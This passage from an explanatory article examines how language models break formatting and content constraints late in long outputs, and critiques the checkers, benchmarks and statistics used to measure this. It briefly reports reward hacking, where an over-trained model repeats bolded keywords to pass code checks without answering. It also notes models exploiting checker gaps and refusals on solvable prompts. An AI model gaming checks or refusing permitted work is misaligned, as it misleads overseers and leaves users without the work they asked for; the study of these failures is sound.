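# Late violations of instructions and formatting rules in long AI outputs

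## Constraints on long outputs and how they are checked

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a user's request, called the prompt, it produces a reply that may be one word or many thousands of words long. Requests for long documents usually include conditions, such as the length, the sections needed, and what the writer must avoid. A *constraint* is an explicit requirement that the output can meet or break, such as a word limit or a banned word. "Write well" is not a constraint in this sense, because nobody could point to the place where the text broke it.

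Models often commit *late violations*, in which they follow a constraint at the start of a long text but break it well into the output. There is no agreed word count for how late the break must come. The earlier compliance matters more than the exact distance because it makes the simplest explanation unlikely, namely that the instruction was beyond the model's ability or had no effect from the start.

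### How a model writes

A model generates text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the reply so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. If c is the prompt and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the software draws token xₜ from the distribution p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The probability of the whole reply is the product of these terms.

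As a model writes a long report, its own text soon makes up most of its input. By the thirtieth section, about 6,000 words may separate the prompt from the next word. The model cannot change a token it has already written unless the surrounding software lets it revise a draft. The reply ends when the model predicts a special end token, as it would any other token, or when it reaches a token limit set by the operator. Many recent models write out some reasoning before the reply. They may use it to plan the sections or list the constraints, and the plan then becomes part of the input for everything after it.

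Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They then train it on requests paired with good replies, which raises the probability of every token in those replies. In a later stage, the model writes several replies to a request, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, sampled 16 replies to each prompt and used code to check whether each reply met its constraints. In such a set-up the reward is for the finished reply, so a reply that breaks a ban in its last line gets the same reward as if it had broken it in the first.

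### A report of forty sections

Suppose a user asks for a report of 40 sections and 8,000 words, give or take 10%. That allows 7,200 to 8,800 words, or about 200 words a section. Each section must end in a one-sentence summary, and one section must be titled "Limitations". Every fifth section must have a table, which makes eight tables, in sections 5, 10 and so on up to 40. The report must contain no bulleted lists.

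In the failed version, the first thirty sections, or roughly 6,000 words, contain no errors, so an editor who carefully checked only the first half of the report would find nothing wrong. Every section from 31 on has a bulleted list, and every section from 34 on lacks a summary. The report has forty sections, the tables and the right length, but no section titled "Limitations".

*Adherence* is the share of constraints, or of places where a constraint applies, that the output satisfies. The two measures can give quite different results. The user set six constraints (number of sections, length, summaries, bullets, tables, "Limitations") and the failed version meets three, so its adherence by constraint is 50%. By place, 33 of the 40 sections end in a summary (82.5%) and 30 of the 40 have no bullets (75%). If a report must meet all six constraints to pass, this one fails, and so would a report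 whose only violation is a single bullet in section 40.

### Code, judges and reward models

A *programmatic checker* is ordinary code that tests a constraint. For the example, it would split the report at its headings, count words, look for lines that open with a bullet mark and search for the string "Limitations". Such code takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and can report the location of the first bullet. But it applies the test literally. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this type. It gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type make a plain string match fail, although any reader would accept the ending.

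To address this, they published two scores. For the strict score, the code tests the reply as written. For the loose score, it tests the original plus every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line (to skip "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, eight versions in all. The reply passes if any version does. This also lets through some real violations. For example, a reply that runs a few words over its limit can pass once the code has removed a line.

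Evaluators cannot use a string search to check whether the last sentence of a section summarizes that section, so they use a *judge*, a language model prompted to score a response, compare responses or rule on a constraint. In *whole-response judging*, the judge scores or rules on the complete response. In *scoped judging*, it receives only the passage to which a constraint applies and a question about that constraint. Zhou and colleagues did not use judges in their test because the quality of the result depends on the judging model, and judges do miss breaches in long texts.

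Code and a language model judge work well together. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test built on the long instructions that developers give to AI agents, checks whether an abstract has at least 100 words by having a language model find the abstract and code count its words. For the summaries in the example, code would first extract each section and its last sentence, and a judge would then decide whether that sentence is a summary.

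A *reward model* is trained to score responses, usually on human or machine preferences between pairs of responses. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), for instance, describes a model for very long texts trained with 150 steps of reinforcement learning against three reward models. A typical reward model gives each response a number but doesn't list the constraints it broke. If a report breaks a rule against bullets in its last ten sections, its score may drop a little or not at all, and a developer can't tell which from the number alone. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models with high overall performance do much worse on long responses.

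### Three questions about a constraint

The *scope* of a constraint is the text it applies to: one section, several sections or the whole response. A *global constraint* applies to the whole response. In the example, the ban on bullets is global, and the rule about tables applies to eight sections. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides a grammar for writing constraints at the level of the word, sentence, paragraph or passage. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "a paragraph in French somewhere" from "section 2.1 in French".

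A checker can pass an output that breaks a rule if it checks the wrong span of text. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) describes a financial report whose executive summary must contain a "Highlights" subsection that mentions "YoY" (year on year). Code that searches the whole response for "YoY" would pass any report that contains it, even one with no executive summary.

One section called "Limitations" satisfies a demand for such a section, whatever the other 39 contain, because the demand is only that at least one exists. A ban on bullets applies to every line, so a single bullet breaks it. The ban is a *prohibition*, also called a negative constraint, which forbids something throughout its scope. A demand on every section has the same logical form, since "each section ends in a summary" forbids sections that do not.

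Rules about counts work like the requirement to include "Limitations" or the ban on bullets, but with higher thresholds. "At least 7,200 words" requires 7,200 instances instead of one, and no single word can break it. "At most 8,800 words" allows 8,800 instances instead of none, and the 8,801st word breaks it. A length with a tolerance, like an exact number of sections, combines a minimum and a maximum. The model violates the minimum by stopping too soon and the maximum by going on too long.

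If a model told not to use bullets writes one in section 31, it has broken the rule at that token, and nothing it writes afterwards can repair that. Only the end of the text can establish that the model kept the rule throughout. A requirement to include a "Limitations" section can be met at any point, but nobody can call the section missing until the text ends. Theorists of computer programs draw a similar distinction between requiring that something bad never happens and requiring that something good eventually does. A program may run forever, so the good thing could always still happen, whereas a report ends, and both kinds of rule can then be checked conclusively.

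The table applies the three questions to the common kinds of constraint. The positional instruction is an addition to the example, which has none.

| Kind | Example | Scope | One instance | Failure is certain | Success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, minimum | At least 7,200 words | Whole text | Counts towards the total | At the end of the text | At word 7,200 |
| Length, maximum | At most 8,800 words | Whole text | Word 8,801 breaks it | At word 8,801 | At the end of the text |
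| Style rule | Each section ends in a one-sentence summary | Every section | One section without a summary breaks it | At the end of that section | At the end of the text |
| Required section | A section called "Limitations" | Whole text | One such section satisfies it | At the end of the text | When the section appears |
| Prohibition | No bulleted lists | Whole text | One bullet breaks it | At that bullet | At the end of the text |
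| Positional instruction | Section 39 has the title "Limitations" | Section 39 | Satisfies it only in that place | At the heading of section 39, or at the end of a text that never gets there | At the heading of section 39 |
| Periodic instruction | A table in every fifth section | Sections 5, 10, …, 40 | One of these without a table breaks it | At the end of that section | At the end of section 40 |

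Some style rules behave differently from the one in the table. A model can break a rule on wording, such as British spelling or no first person, at any token, so in practice the rule works as a prohibition, but it can break a rule on how sections close only at the end of a section.

If a single instance can break a rule, the rule stays at risk until the end of the text it covers, so a model can write 39 correct sections and still fail. Once the model has met a minimum or written a required section, that requirement stays met. Software that checks the report as the model writes it could therefore stop at the first bullet in section 31, but it could not report "Limitations" as missing at that point, because the model might still write it later. A user who wants an earlier warning can give the section a fixed place, as in the positional row. The software can then detect that the section is missing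 when another heading appears in its place, without waiting for the end of the text.

Some constraints apply only if something else happens in the output. Qi and colleagues give the example of a keyword that the reply must contain if it exceeds 100 words. The model has to detect by itself when the reply passes that length. Conditional constraints, whether triggered by the input or the output, were among the hardest in their test. o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model that had the best overall score, met 37.5% of them, compared with 59.8% of the constraints stated plainly.

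### Cases that strain the definitions

Whether a banned word in a quotation breaks a constraint depends on the constraint's scope. If a user bans the word "crisis" and the report quotes a minister who used it, a string search reports a breach, though many editors would not. A ban that covers the whole response also covers quotations. A user who wants to exempt them has to say so in the constraint, and the checker then has to find where each quotation begins and ends. Two IFEval prompts are themselves at fault, because no reading of "entire response" resolves their conflicting instructions. One asks for a sentence about "youngins" and their phones in more formal words and bans "youngins" from the entire response, but also tells the model to begin by repeating the original line, which contains the word. The other allows the word "right" at most once and has the model repeat a request that contains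 it twice.

Code that only searches for the heading "Limitations" will pass an output with nothing under that heading. A section normally includes text, so the checker should also require at least one sentence below the heading, and whoever writes the checker should settle this before seeing any outputs. Even then, a model may satisfy a constraint without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues print a reply from a model that had been trained too heavily on code-checked rewards. The prompt posed a problem about the price of potted flowers and asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and a few keywords, with "interview" appearing at least five times. The reply just repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions a price. Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a reward model's score to the result of the code check, so that a reply also has to answer the question.

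A model may also break a rule and then return to following it. If the bullets had appeared only in sections 31 to 33, the ban would have failed at the same token as in the original failed version, and both reports would have received the same pass-or-fail verdict. Their adherence by place would differ, with 37 of 40 sections clean instead of 30. This difference matters for explaining the failure, because a model that returns to a rule has not lost it permanently. Both reports contain a late violation, since the term refers only to the first breach.

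The missing "Limitations" section doesn't fit the definition of a late violation well, because no token in the report is wrong. An observer can be certain of the omission only at the last token, but the model may have gone wrong earlier, possibly while planning, before it wrote the first word. An omission has a location only if the prompt specified where the missing text belonged. If a summary due at the end of section 34 is missing, the violation is located there and counts as late. *Section skipping*, in which the model jumps from an early section to a much later one, also has a location if the user numbered the sections. When a required section has no fixed place, a study should record the failure against the whole text and leave its position blank. Dating such omissions to the last token would make late failures look more common than they are.

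Finally, the text may break off because it reached the operator's cap. *Premature stopping* means that the output ends before it reaches the requested length or number of sections, whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the study of models. If a model asked for 40 sections picks the end-of-reply token after section 36, it has failed to write four of them. If the software cut it off there, it might otherwise have written the rest. The interface through which a program calls a model normally reports which happened, but a saved text alone may not show it. The story task in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), a benchmark that runs up to 500 chapters, includes an instruction to close the document with the word "Finished" between asterisks. If the marker is there, the model ended the text itself. If it is missing, either the cap cut the text or the model left the marker out. When the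 cap cuts a text, breaches before the cut still count in full, but requirements that only the end of the text can settle are better left out of the tally than scored as broken.

Such caps also affect what models learn. In most of their experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues limited training replies to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. An 8,000-word report needs more than 10,000 tokens, so the model in those runs could never have been rewarded for following a rule through section 40, or even section 10.

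### What the early tests covered

IFEval, published in November 2023, consists of 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types that code can check. Zhou and colleagues added randomly chosen constraints to simple requests, had a language model remove the illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then reviewed the results by hand. They reported the share of individual constraints that a model met and the share of prompts for which it met every constraint. On the strict score, GPT-4, as of November 2023, met 83.6% of the constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. PaLM 2 Small, a Google model from the same year, scored 55.8% and 43.1%.

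The list of 25 types includes most of the kinds in the table above: prohibitions (no commas, no capital letters, no use of certain words), minimum and maximum lengths, required keywords, and a few positional instructions, such as a fixed closing phrase or a given first word for the third paragraph. None of the constraints recurs at regular intervals, and almost all of them apply to the whole response. The responses are also short. The highest required word count is 1,200, for an essay on the differences between Sunni and Shi'a Muslims, and many of the prompts are for a haiku, a tweet or a joke. An essay of 1,200 words corresponds to the first six sections of the example, so IFEval could not measure whether a model still follows a rule after 6,000 words.

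By 2025, as Pyatkin and colleagues noted, even small models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Their own benchmark, IFBench, applied 58 new types of constraint to 300 prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models of early 2025, scored below 50% on it. They conclude that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. This is plausible, but the new constraints are also harder by design, so the gap between the two scores reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. Another, a periodic instruction, requires every Nth word of the reply to be in French, which few human writers would manage at the first attempt.

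In 2025, Qi and colleagues instead tested long instructions, which were taken from real applications and averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best models met just under 60% of the constraints and satisfied every constraint in only 27% of the instructions. However, a system can have trouble with long instructions but not with long outputs, or the reverse.

### Constraints inside constraints

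IFHierBench, from July 2026, also tests scope, using 600 prompts whose constraints form a tree. At depth 0, a single layer of constraints applies to the response. At depth 3, the response must contain a part within a part within a part, with conditions on each. To see whether people write such requests, Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from software projects on GitHub. Of the 606 that prescribed a structured format, 411 (68%) placed at least one format requirement inside another, though only 25 went three or more levels deep. The forty-section report is a mild case of this nesting, since each of its sections must end with a summary sentence.

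The checker follows the tree, and at each node it extracts the text that the node governs, such as the section under a heading, then runs a test written for that type of constraint. If it cannot find the text, the node and everything beneath it fail. This avoids the mistake with "YoY", because without an executive summary there is no "Highlights" section to search, so the keyword test fails. Code can check all 35 types of constraint, so the benchmark does not use a judge.

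Scores fall steeply with depth. The table shows three of the seven models; the other four satisfied between 1% and 4% of prompts at depth 3.

| Model and measure | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompts with every constraint met | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, single constraints met | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompts with every constraint met | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
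| Claude Opus 4.6, single constraints met | 93.0% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompts with every constraint met | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single constraints met | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% |

Mao and Chen attribute the decline to models having seen too few nested instructions in training. The results from depth 0 to depth 1 support this, since both measures drop sharply for all three models. From depth 1 to depth 3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 do about as well on single constraints, and only the share of fully satisfied prompts keeps falling, most likely because deeper prompts carry more constraints and so there are more ways to fail. The rule that everything beneath a missing part also fails makes some failures look larger than they are. One wrong format at the top of the tree can make Gemini 3 Flash fail a dozen constraints that it might have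 met in a different layout.

The decimals also overstate the precision of the comparison between models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at high reasoning effort, while two of the weaker models ran in compressed form on a single graphics card.

The tasks come from IFEval, with the old constraints removed and new ones added. One prompt at depth 3 asks for a riddle about the word "key" in the form of a data record containing a list of three different sources, with item 2 in lowercase. The reply to such a prompt fits on a few lines, yet GPT-5.5 failed almost two thirds of the prompts at this depth. A violation in section 31 of a report may therefore not be caused by the thirty sections before it.

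## Declining adherence versus more chances to fail

The statement that adherence degrades with length can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a long text gives a model more chances to break a rule, so fewer long texts are free of violations. This is true of any writer who makes occasional mistakes, even at a constant rate. The stronger claim is that the model becomes less reliable as it writes, so a forbidden bullet point is more likely in section 40 than in section 1. Only the stronger claim needs an explanation based on how models work or how developers train them, and many published scores cannot distinguish it from the weaker one.

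### The per-section violation rate

The *per-section violation rate* is the probability that a section breaks a constraint, given that the earlier sections complied. If hᵢ is the rate in section i, the probability that a text of n sections complies throughout is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If the rate is h in every section, this becomes (1 − h)ⁿ.

Suppose a model is asked for a report without bullets and has a constant 2% chance of using them in each section. It will avoid bullets in 90% of five-section reports but in only 45% of forty-section reports. In 22% of the forty-section reports, the first bullet will appear after section 20. Late violations can therefore be common even when adherence does not decline.

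If adherence really declines, h, the chance of a violation in each section, rises with position. If h is 1% for the first twenty sections and 5% for the next twenty, 29% of reports comply throughout. A constant rate of 3% gives almost the same result, so we can't distinguish the two cases by the share of reports that comply throughout, but we can by where the first violation occurs.

| Violation rate per section | No breach in 40 sections | First breach in sections 1–20 | First breach in sections 21–40 |
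|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| 3% throughout | 30% | 46% | 25% |
| 1%, then 5% from section 21 | 29% | 18% | 52% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula for a chain of N reasoning steps that each fail independently with probability ε, where the answer is right only if every step is right. The probability of success is then (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). This bound is a useful estimate when ε is small. For 40 sections, each with a 2% chance of failure, it gives e^(−0.8), or about 45%.

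### When the simple formula fails

The product of the separate rates is exact as long as each rate refers only to reports that are clean so far. It can be wrong if a researcher estimates the rate in section 30, for example, from all the reports, including those that already contain bullets. The two ways of estimating the rate agree if the sections are independent, meaning that a bullet in one section doesn't change the chance of a bullet in another. The short form (1 − h)ⁿ also assumes the same rate in every section and every report.

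Violations are not independent if one leads to more. Sinha and colleagues named this pattern self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They read failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled it, though they warned that deciding which step went wrong is subjective. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports, in a summary of their controlled experiments, that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning and that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

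Self-conditioning can look like a decline in adherence with length. Suppose each section has a 2% chance of containing bullets until the first bullet appears, and a 50% chance afterwards. Then 2% of reports have bullets in section 1 and 28% have them in section 40. Yet 45% of reports are still clean at the end, as before, because the chance of a first bullet stays at 2% per section.

Differences between reports have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the prompts never lead to bullets and the other half have a 4% chance of doing so in each section. The average rate in section 1 is 2%, but 60% of forty-section reports comply throughout, compared with 45% if every prompt had a 2% rate. By section 40, most of the reports still without bullets come from prompts that never lead to them, so the measured rate among these reports has dropped to 0.7% although no single report has become safer. *How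 Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works through the same mathematics for repeated attempts at test problems. If every problem has the same chance p of success per attempt, the share still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p varies between problems, the share can fall much more slowly. In a study of long texts, this effect could hide a real decline in adherence.

Sections also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors on long puzzle-like tasks were concentrated on a few hard steps. In a report, a rule against bullets is far harder to follow in a list of recommendations than in a historical account, and recommendations usually come near the end. The violation rate would then rise in the last sections because of their content, and the same sections might have failed just as often if placed first.

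### A similar product across constraints

If failures are independent, the chance of meeting all the constraints in a prompt is the product of the chances of meeting each one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this kind of product across constraints instead of positions. She gave 15 models prompts for short texts with one to twelve simultaneous constraints, drawn from 36 types, and used code to check each constraint, though some of the checks have gaps that models exploit.

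Failures of different constraints were nearly independent. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva computed a correlation that is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The mean was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, when a model writes the wrong number of sentences, every constraint that relies on the sentence count fails.

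Even so, the product rule is badly wrong when applied to the averages. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time, so the rule predicts they would meet all eight only 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). They actually did so 5.7% of the time. The gap arises because 41% is an average over very different models and constraints. Across all her prompts, GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the individual constraints and Kimi K2.6 met 15.5%. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%. Their average is 41%, but the first meets all eight 17% of the time and the second almost never, so the pair averages 8%. For the same reason, applying a violation rate averaged over many models and prompts to forty sections would overstate how often long reports contain a violation.

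Vasileva's own comparison of actual success with the rate expected if constraints were independent has a related flaw. For prompts with a single constraint, the two should match, because there is only one pass rate and nothing to multiply it by. Yet actual success is 26 points above the prediction, most likely because the prediction uses pass rates averaged over prompts with one to twelve constraints.

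Her results also show a real decline in adherence. The pass rate for an individual constraint fell from about 72% when it was the only one to 41% when there were eight, and each additional constraint cut it to roughly 92% of its previous value. More constraints therefore gave the models more ways to fail and also made them more likely to fail each one. The first effect was larger in *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), which kept the task the same and added up to ten instructions, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Adherence to individual instructions held relatively steady, while the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied fell steeply.

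*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that with 80 rules, none of five models produced an essay that met them all. It describes this as a hard floor, but it may not be one. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 80 in fewer than 2% of its essays, so a modest sample could easily include none of them.

Vasileva found that when a model failed to avoid a banned letter, 70.6% of the violations fell in the first fifth of the text. If these are first violations, a constant rate high enough to put so many of them this early would leave fewer than 1% of the texts clean, yet models kept about half of these bans. The attempts more likely fall into two groups, with the model avoiding the letter in one and doing little to avoid it in the other. That fits her remark that models use the banned letter almost at once or not at all. The result also shows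 that the violation rate does not have to rise with position, at least for this kind of rule in a short text.

### LongGenBench

The best-known evidence that models get worse over the course of a long text comes from models from 2024. *LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests models in four scenarios: a year's diary, a year of restaurant menus, the design of a skyscraper and the plan of a city. The short versions, of about 16,000 tokens, ask for 52 weekly entries, 100 floors or 100 city blocks. The long versions, of about 32,000 tokens, ask for daily entries, a taller tower or a grid of 361 blocks. Each entry, floor or block is a subtask with its own heading and a minimum length, such as 150 words for a floor.

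Each prompt adds seven instructions about content. Five are single instructions, which place something at one point, such as an aerial gym on the 34th floor. One is a range instruction, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and one is periodic, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The locations are random. In these examples, the range and periodic instructions each create nine places to check, compared with five for all the single instructions together.

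To score an output, software splits it into subtasks and finds those that an instruction applies to. Llama 3.3 70B then judges, one subtask at a time, whether the required item is present. Its verdicts matched human labels in all 300 cases that Wu and colleagues checked by hand.

They reported three scores. The names of the last two abbreviate "Specific Task Instruction Completion":

- Completion rate = subtasks written ÷ subtasks requested
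- STIC-1 = instructions met ÷ instructions that apply to the subtasks written
- STIC-2 = instructions met ÷ all instructions in the prompt

In these formulas, a periodic or range instruction counts once for each place where it applies. Wu and colleagues give the example of a three-floor building that needs a coffee shop and a reception desk on floor 1 and a washroom on every floor. The model writes only two floors, with a coffee shop and a washroom on the first and a washroom on the second, so the completion rate is 2/3. Four requirements apply to the two floors written, and the model meets three of them, so STIC-1 is 3/4. The full prompt has five requirements, so STIC-2 is 3/5.

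Scores were low even for the short versions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest completion rate, at 97.0% of the subtasks, but met only 33.4% of all the instructions. GPT-4o completed 67.2%, because it tended to respond to requests for long output with a few examples instead. Neither model was tested on the long versions, because their output limit was 16,000 tokens.

Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on range instructions and much worse on periodic ones. A periodic instruction such as "every four weeks starting from week 10" requires some arithmetic at each entry, so a model may get an entry wrong even if it hasn't lost track of the instruction.

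Wu and colleagues also compared LongGenBench with RULER, a test of how well models find and use information in long inputs. The correlation between the two was 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000. They conclude that reading and writing long texts require overlapping but different skills. But the chart of this comparison includes only five models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.66 could easily be due to chance.

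### How unfinished outputs change the scores

Eleven models attempted both lengths. STIC-1 rose from the short to the long version for all eleven, while STIC-2 fell for ten. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Completion rate, 16K → 32K | STIC-1, 16K → 32K | STIC-2, 16K → 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
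| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |
| FILM-7B | 36.0% → 37.4% | 22.4% → 30.9% | 9.0% → 10.9% |
| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 26.9% → 7.4% | 46.4% → 62.9% | 11.3% → 6.0% |

Phi-3.5-8x7B is the extreme case. In the long version, it has the highest STIC-1 of all the models (62.9%) and one of the lowest STIC-2 scores (6.0%), both because it wrote so little. STIC-1 covers only the instructions for subtasks the model wrote, while STIC-2 also counts instructions for missing subtasks as failures. Dividing STIC-2 by STIC-1 therefore gives the share of instructions that applied to subtasks the model wrote, which is about 10% here.

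Wu and colleagues take the fall in STIC-2 as a sign that models struggle to maintain adherence over longer texts, but the score can also fall because models complete less of a longer text, even if they follow instructions equally well throughout. Suppose a model meets 40% of the instructions in the part it writes, regardless of their position, and writes 90% of a short text but 60% of a long one. If the instructions are spread evenly, its STIC-2 drops from 36% to 24%. The published scores match this account closely, since the ten models whose STIC-2 fell are the same ten whose completion rate fell. Only FILM-7B fell on neither measure.

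The rise in STIC-1 is no better evidence that models improve in longer texts. If a model stops early, STIC-1 covers only the beginning of the text, where a model whose adherence declines would do best. If Phi-3.5-8x7B's average completion rates held for the city plan, it wrote about 27 of 100 blocks in the short version and about 27 of 361 in the long one. It may have written about the same amount both times, in which case comparing its two STIC-1 scores can't show the effect of output length.

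The overall score makes the problem worse because it penalizes missing subtasks twice. Wu and colleagues multiply the completion rate by STIC-2, which already includes a penalty for them. They also considered reporting only STIC-2 because it is easier to understand, but without the other two figures, readers could not tell whether a model had ignored instructions or stopped writing.

There is also some doubt about the numbers. Another version of *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2024) gives different values for several models. In that version, STIC-2 falls for eight of the eleven models instead of ten, though STIC-1 still rises for all eleven. Signs of the same discrepancy appear within the conference version. Its appendix explains why Qwen2-7B has a higher STIC-1 than Llama 3.1 8B and gives Qwen2-7B's score as 27.9%, but its main table lists that score as 23.3%, which is lower than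 Llama 3.1 8B's.

Unfinished outputs still distort tests of newer models. In Vasileva's study, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when she raised its token limit from 4,096 to 16,384, because its reasoning had used up the smaller limit. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on solvable prompts were refusals, which count as broken constraints. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* reports that two small models wrote fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200, but this could also be partly because some texts ended too soon.

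### The fall after 4,000 tokens

Comparing the short and long versions therefore can't establish a decline in adherence. Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by plotting accuracy against position in the text. They report that models followed instructions well at first, but that adherence fell markedly after about 4,000 tokens and fell further as outputs approached 16,000. In English, 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, or the first twenty floors of the skyscraper if each is the minimum length.

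These curves at least address the right question, but they are hard to interpret, partly because Wu and colleagues smoothed them with a moving average, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbors. Smoothing turns a sudden drop into a slope that begins before the drop does, so the curves can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or at a single point, and the 4,000-token figure is approximate.

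The curves also depend on how missing subtasks are scored. Wu and colleagues do not say, when describing the curves, whether a floor that a model never wrote counts as a failure. If it does, Qwen2-7B's curve would fall at around floor 60 of the skyscraper, where the model typically stopped, even if it followed instructions equally well on every floor it wrote.

The mix of instructions may also change with position. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the periodic instructions start at floor 20 or week 10. If that is typical, later entries contain more of the hardest instructions than the earliest ones do, so accuracy would fall even if the model's skill at each type of instruction stayed the same.

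Some of the outputs clearly got worse. Wu and colleagues describe a diary that follows the instructions in weeks 6 and 7 but by week 15 has misplaced events and off-topic content. They also found significant repetition in about 45% of the long outputs. A model that repeats earlier entries will miss new instructions, so some of the decline may reflect a general breakdown of the text rather than a specific loss of the instructions. These findings suggest that h rose with position in at least some of the 2024 models, but the published curves do not show by how much.

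Averaging over models can mislead, just as smoothing over positions can. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) scored adherence after each turn of a five-turn conversation, with prompts that put pressure on the constraints. For Gemini Flash-Lite, 88% of the total drop occurred at the second turn, and adherence then stayed roughly level. GPT-5.4 showed no drop. Averaging the two would show a moderate decline that neither model had.

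### A measurement by position in 2026 models

The study that comes closest to measuring the violation rate by position is *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026). McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A file in each project told the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed with a comment containing the tag "@tracked". The larger tasks produced about 15 to 18 functions per session. A program then checked each function for the comment. In sessions without the instruction, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent added it in other sessions because of the rule.

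The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function in a session. If compliance starts at 80%, a steady fall in the odds at this rate brings it to 69% after ten more functions and 56% after twenty. The trend was in the same direction on a second, larger code base and with Claude Opus 4.6.

The decline varied a great deal between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function. When it revised a sidebar, they fell by 4.5%. When it added a login system, McMillan found an early decline followed by a recovery, with no overall trend. Compliance across all the tasks rose slightly late in the sessions, which he attributes to a change in the kind of code, as later functions more often belonged to pages and layouts, where compliance was high throughout. Among the dashboard's component files, compliance fell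 from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on. The changing mix of code thus partly concealed a decline, whereas the changing mix of items in LongGenBench may have exaggerated one.

This is better evidence for a real decline than the LongGenBench scores, because it tracks one simple rule through the session and doesn't count functions the agent never wrote as failures. But McMillan found the trend in an exploratory analysis and says it needs independent replication. The analysis also includes functions written after the first omission. The median first omission came at the fourth function, so many of the later observations come from sessions in which the agent had already broken the rule, and self-conditioning could account for part of the slope. A session also differs from one long reply because the agent reads files and runs commands between functions.

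### What would settle the matter

A decisive study would measure the violation rate at each position and count unfinished outputs separately. Researchers would ask for many long reports under a rule that applies equally to every section, such as the ban on bullets. For each section i, they would calculate what share of the reports that reached it without an earlier violation broke the rule there. This share directly estimates hᵢ, and they should publish it without smoothing, with the number of reports behind each point.

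A report that stops after section 25 would count towards the rates for sections 1 to 25 but not for later sections. A separate table would record where each report ended and whether the model or the token limit ended it. Medical researchers treat patients who leave a trial early in much the same way. The method assumes that the reports that stopped early would have followed the instructions about as well as the others if they had continued. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the reports that stopped already had more violations in their early sections.

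The order of topics should vary between reports, so that sections that invite bullets do not always come last. Generating several reports per prompt would help separate the effect of the prompt on violations from the effect of a section's position. A second curve, for sections after the first breach, would measure self-conditioning. Researchers could also compare section 5 of a five-section report with section 5 of a forty-section report. The amount of text already written would be about the same, so any difference would come from the length of the request.

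Such a study need not be very large. Among 200 finished reports of forty sections each, a constant rate of 3% per section would give about 91 reports with their first bullet in the first half and 50 with it in the second. If the rate rose from 1% to 5% after section 20, those numbers would be about 36 and 105. About 59 reports would have no bullets in either case, so a study that reported only the share of clean reports could not distinguish the two.

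## Length limits and required sections

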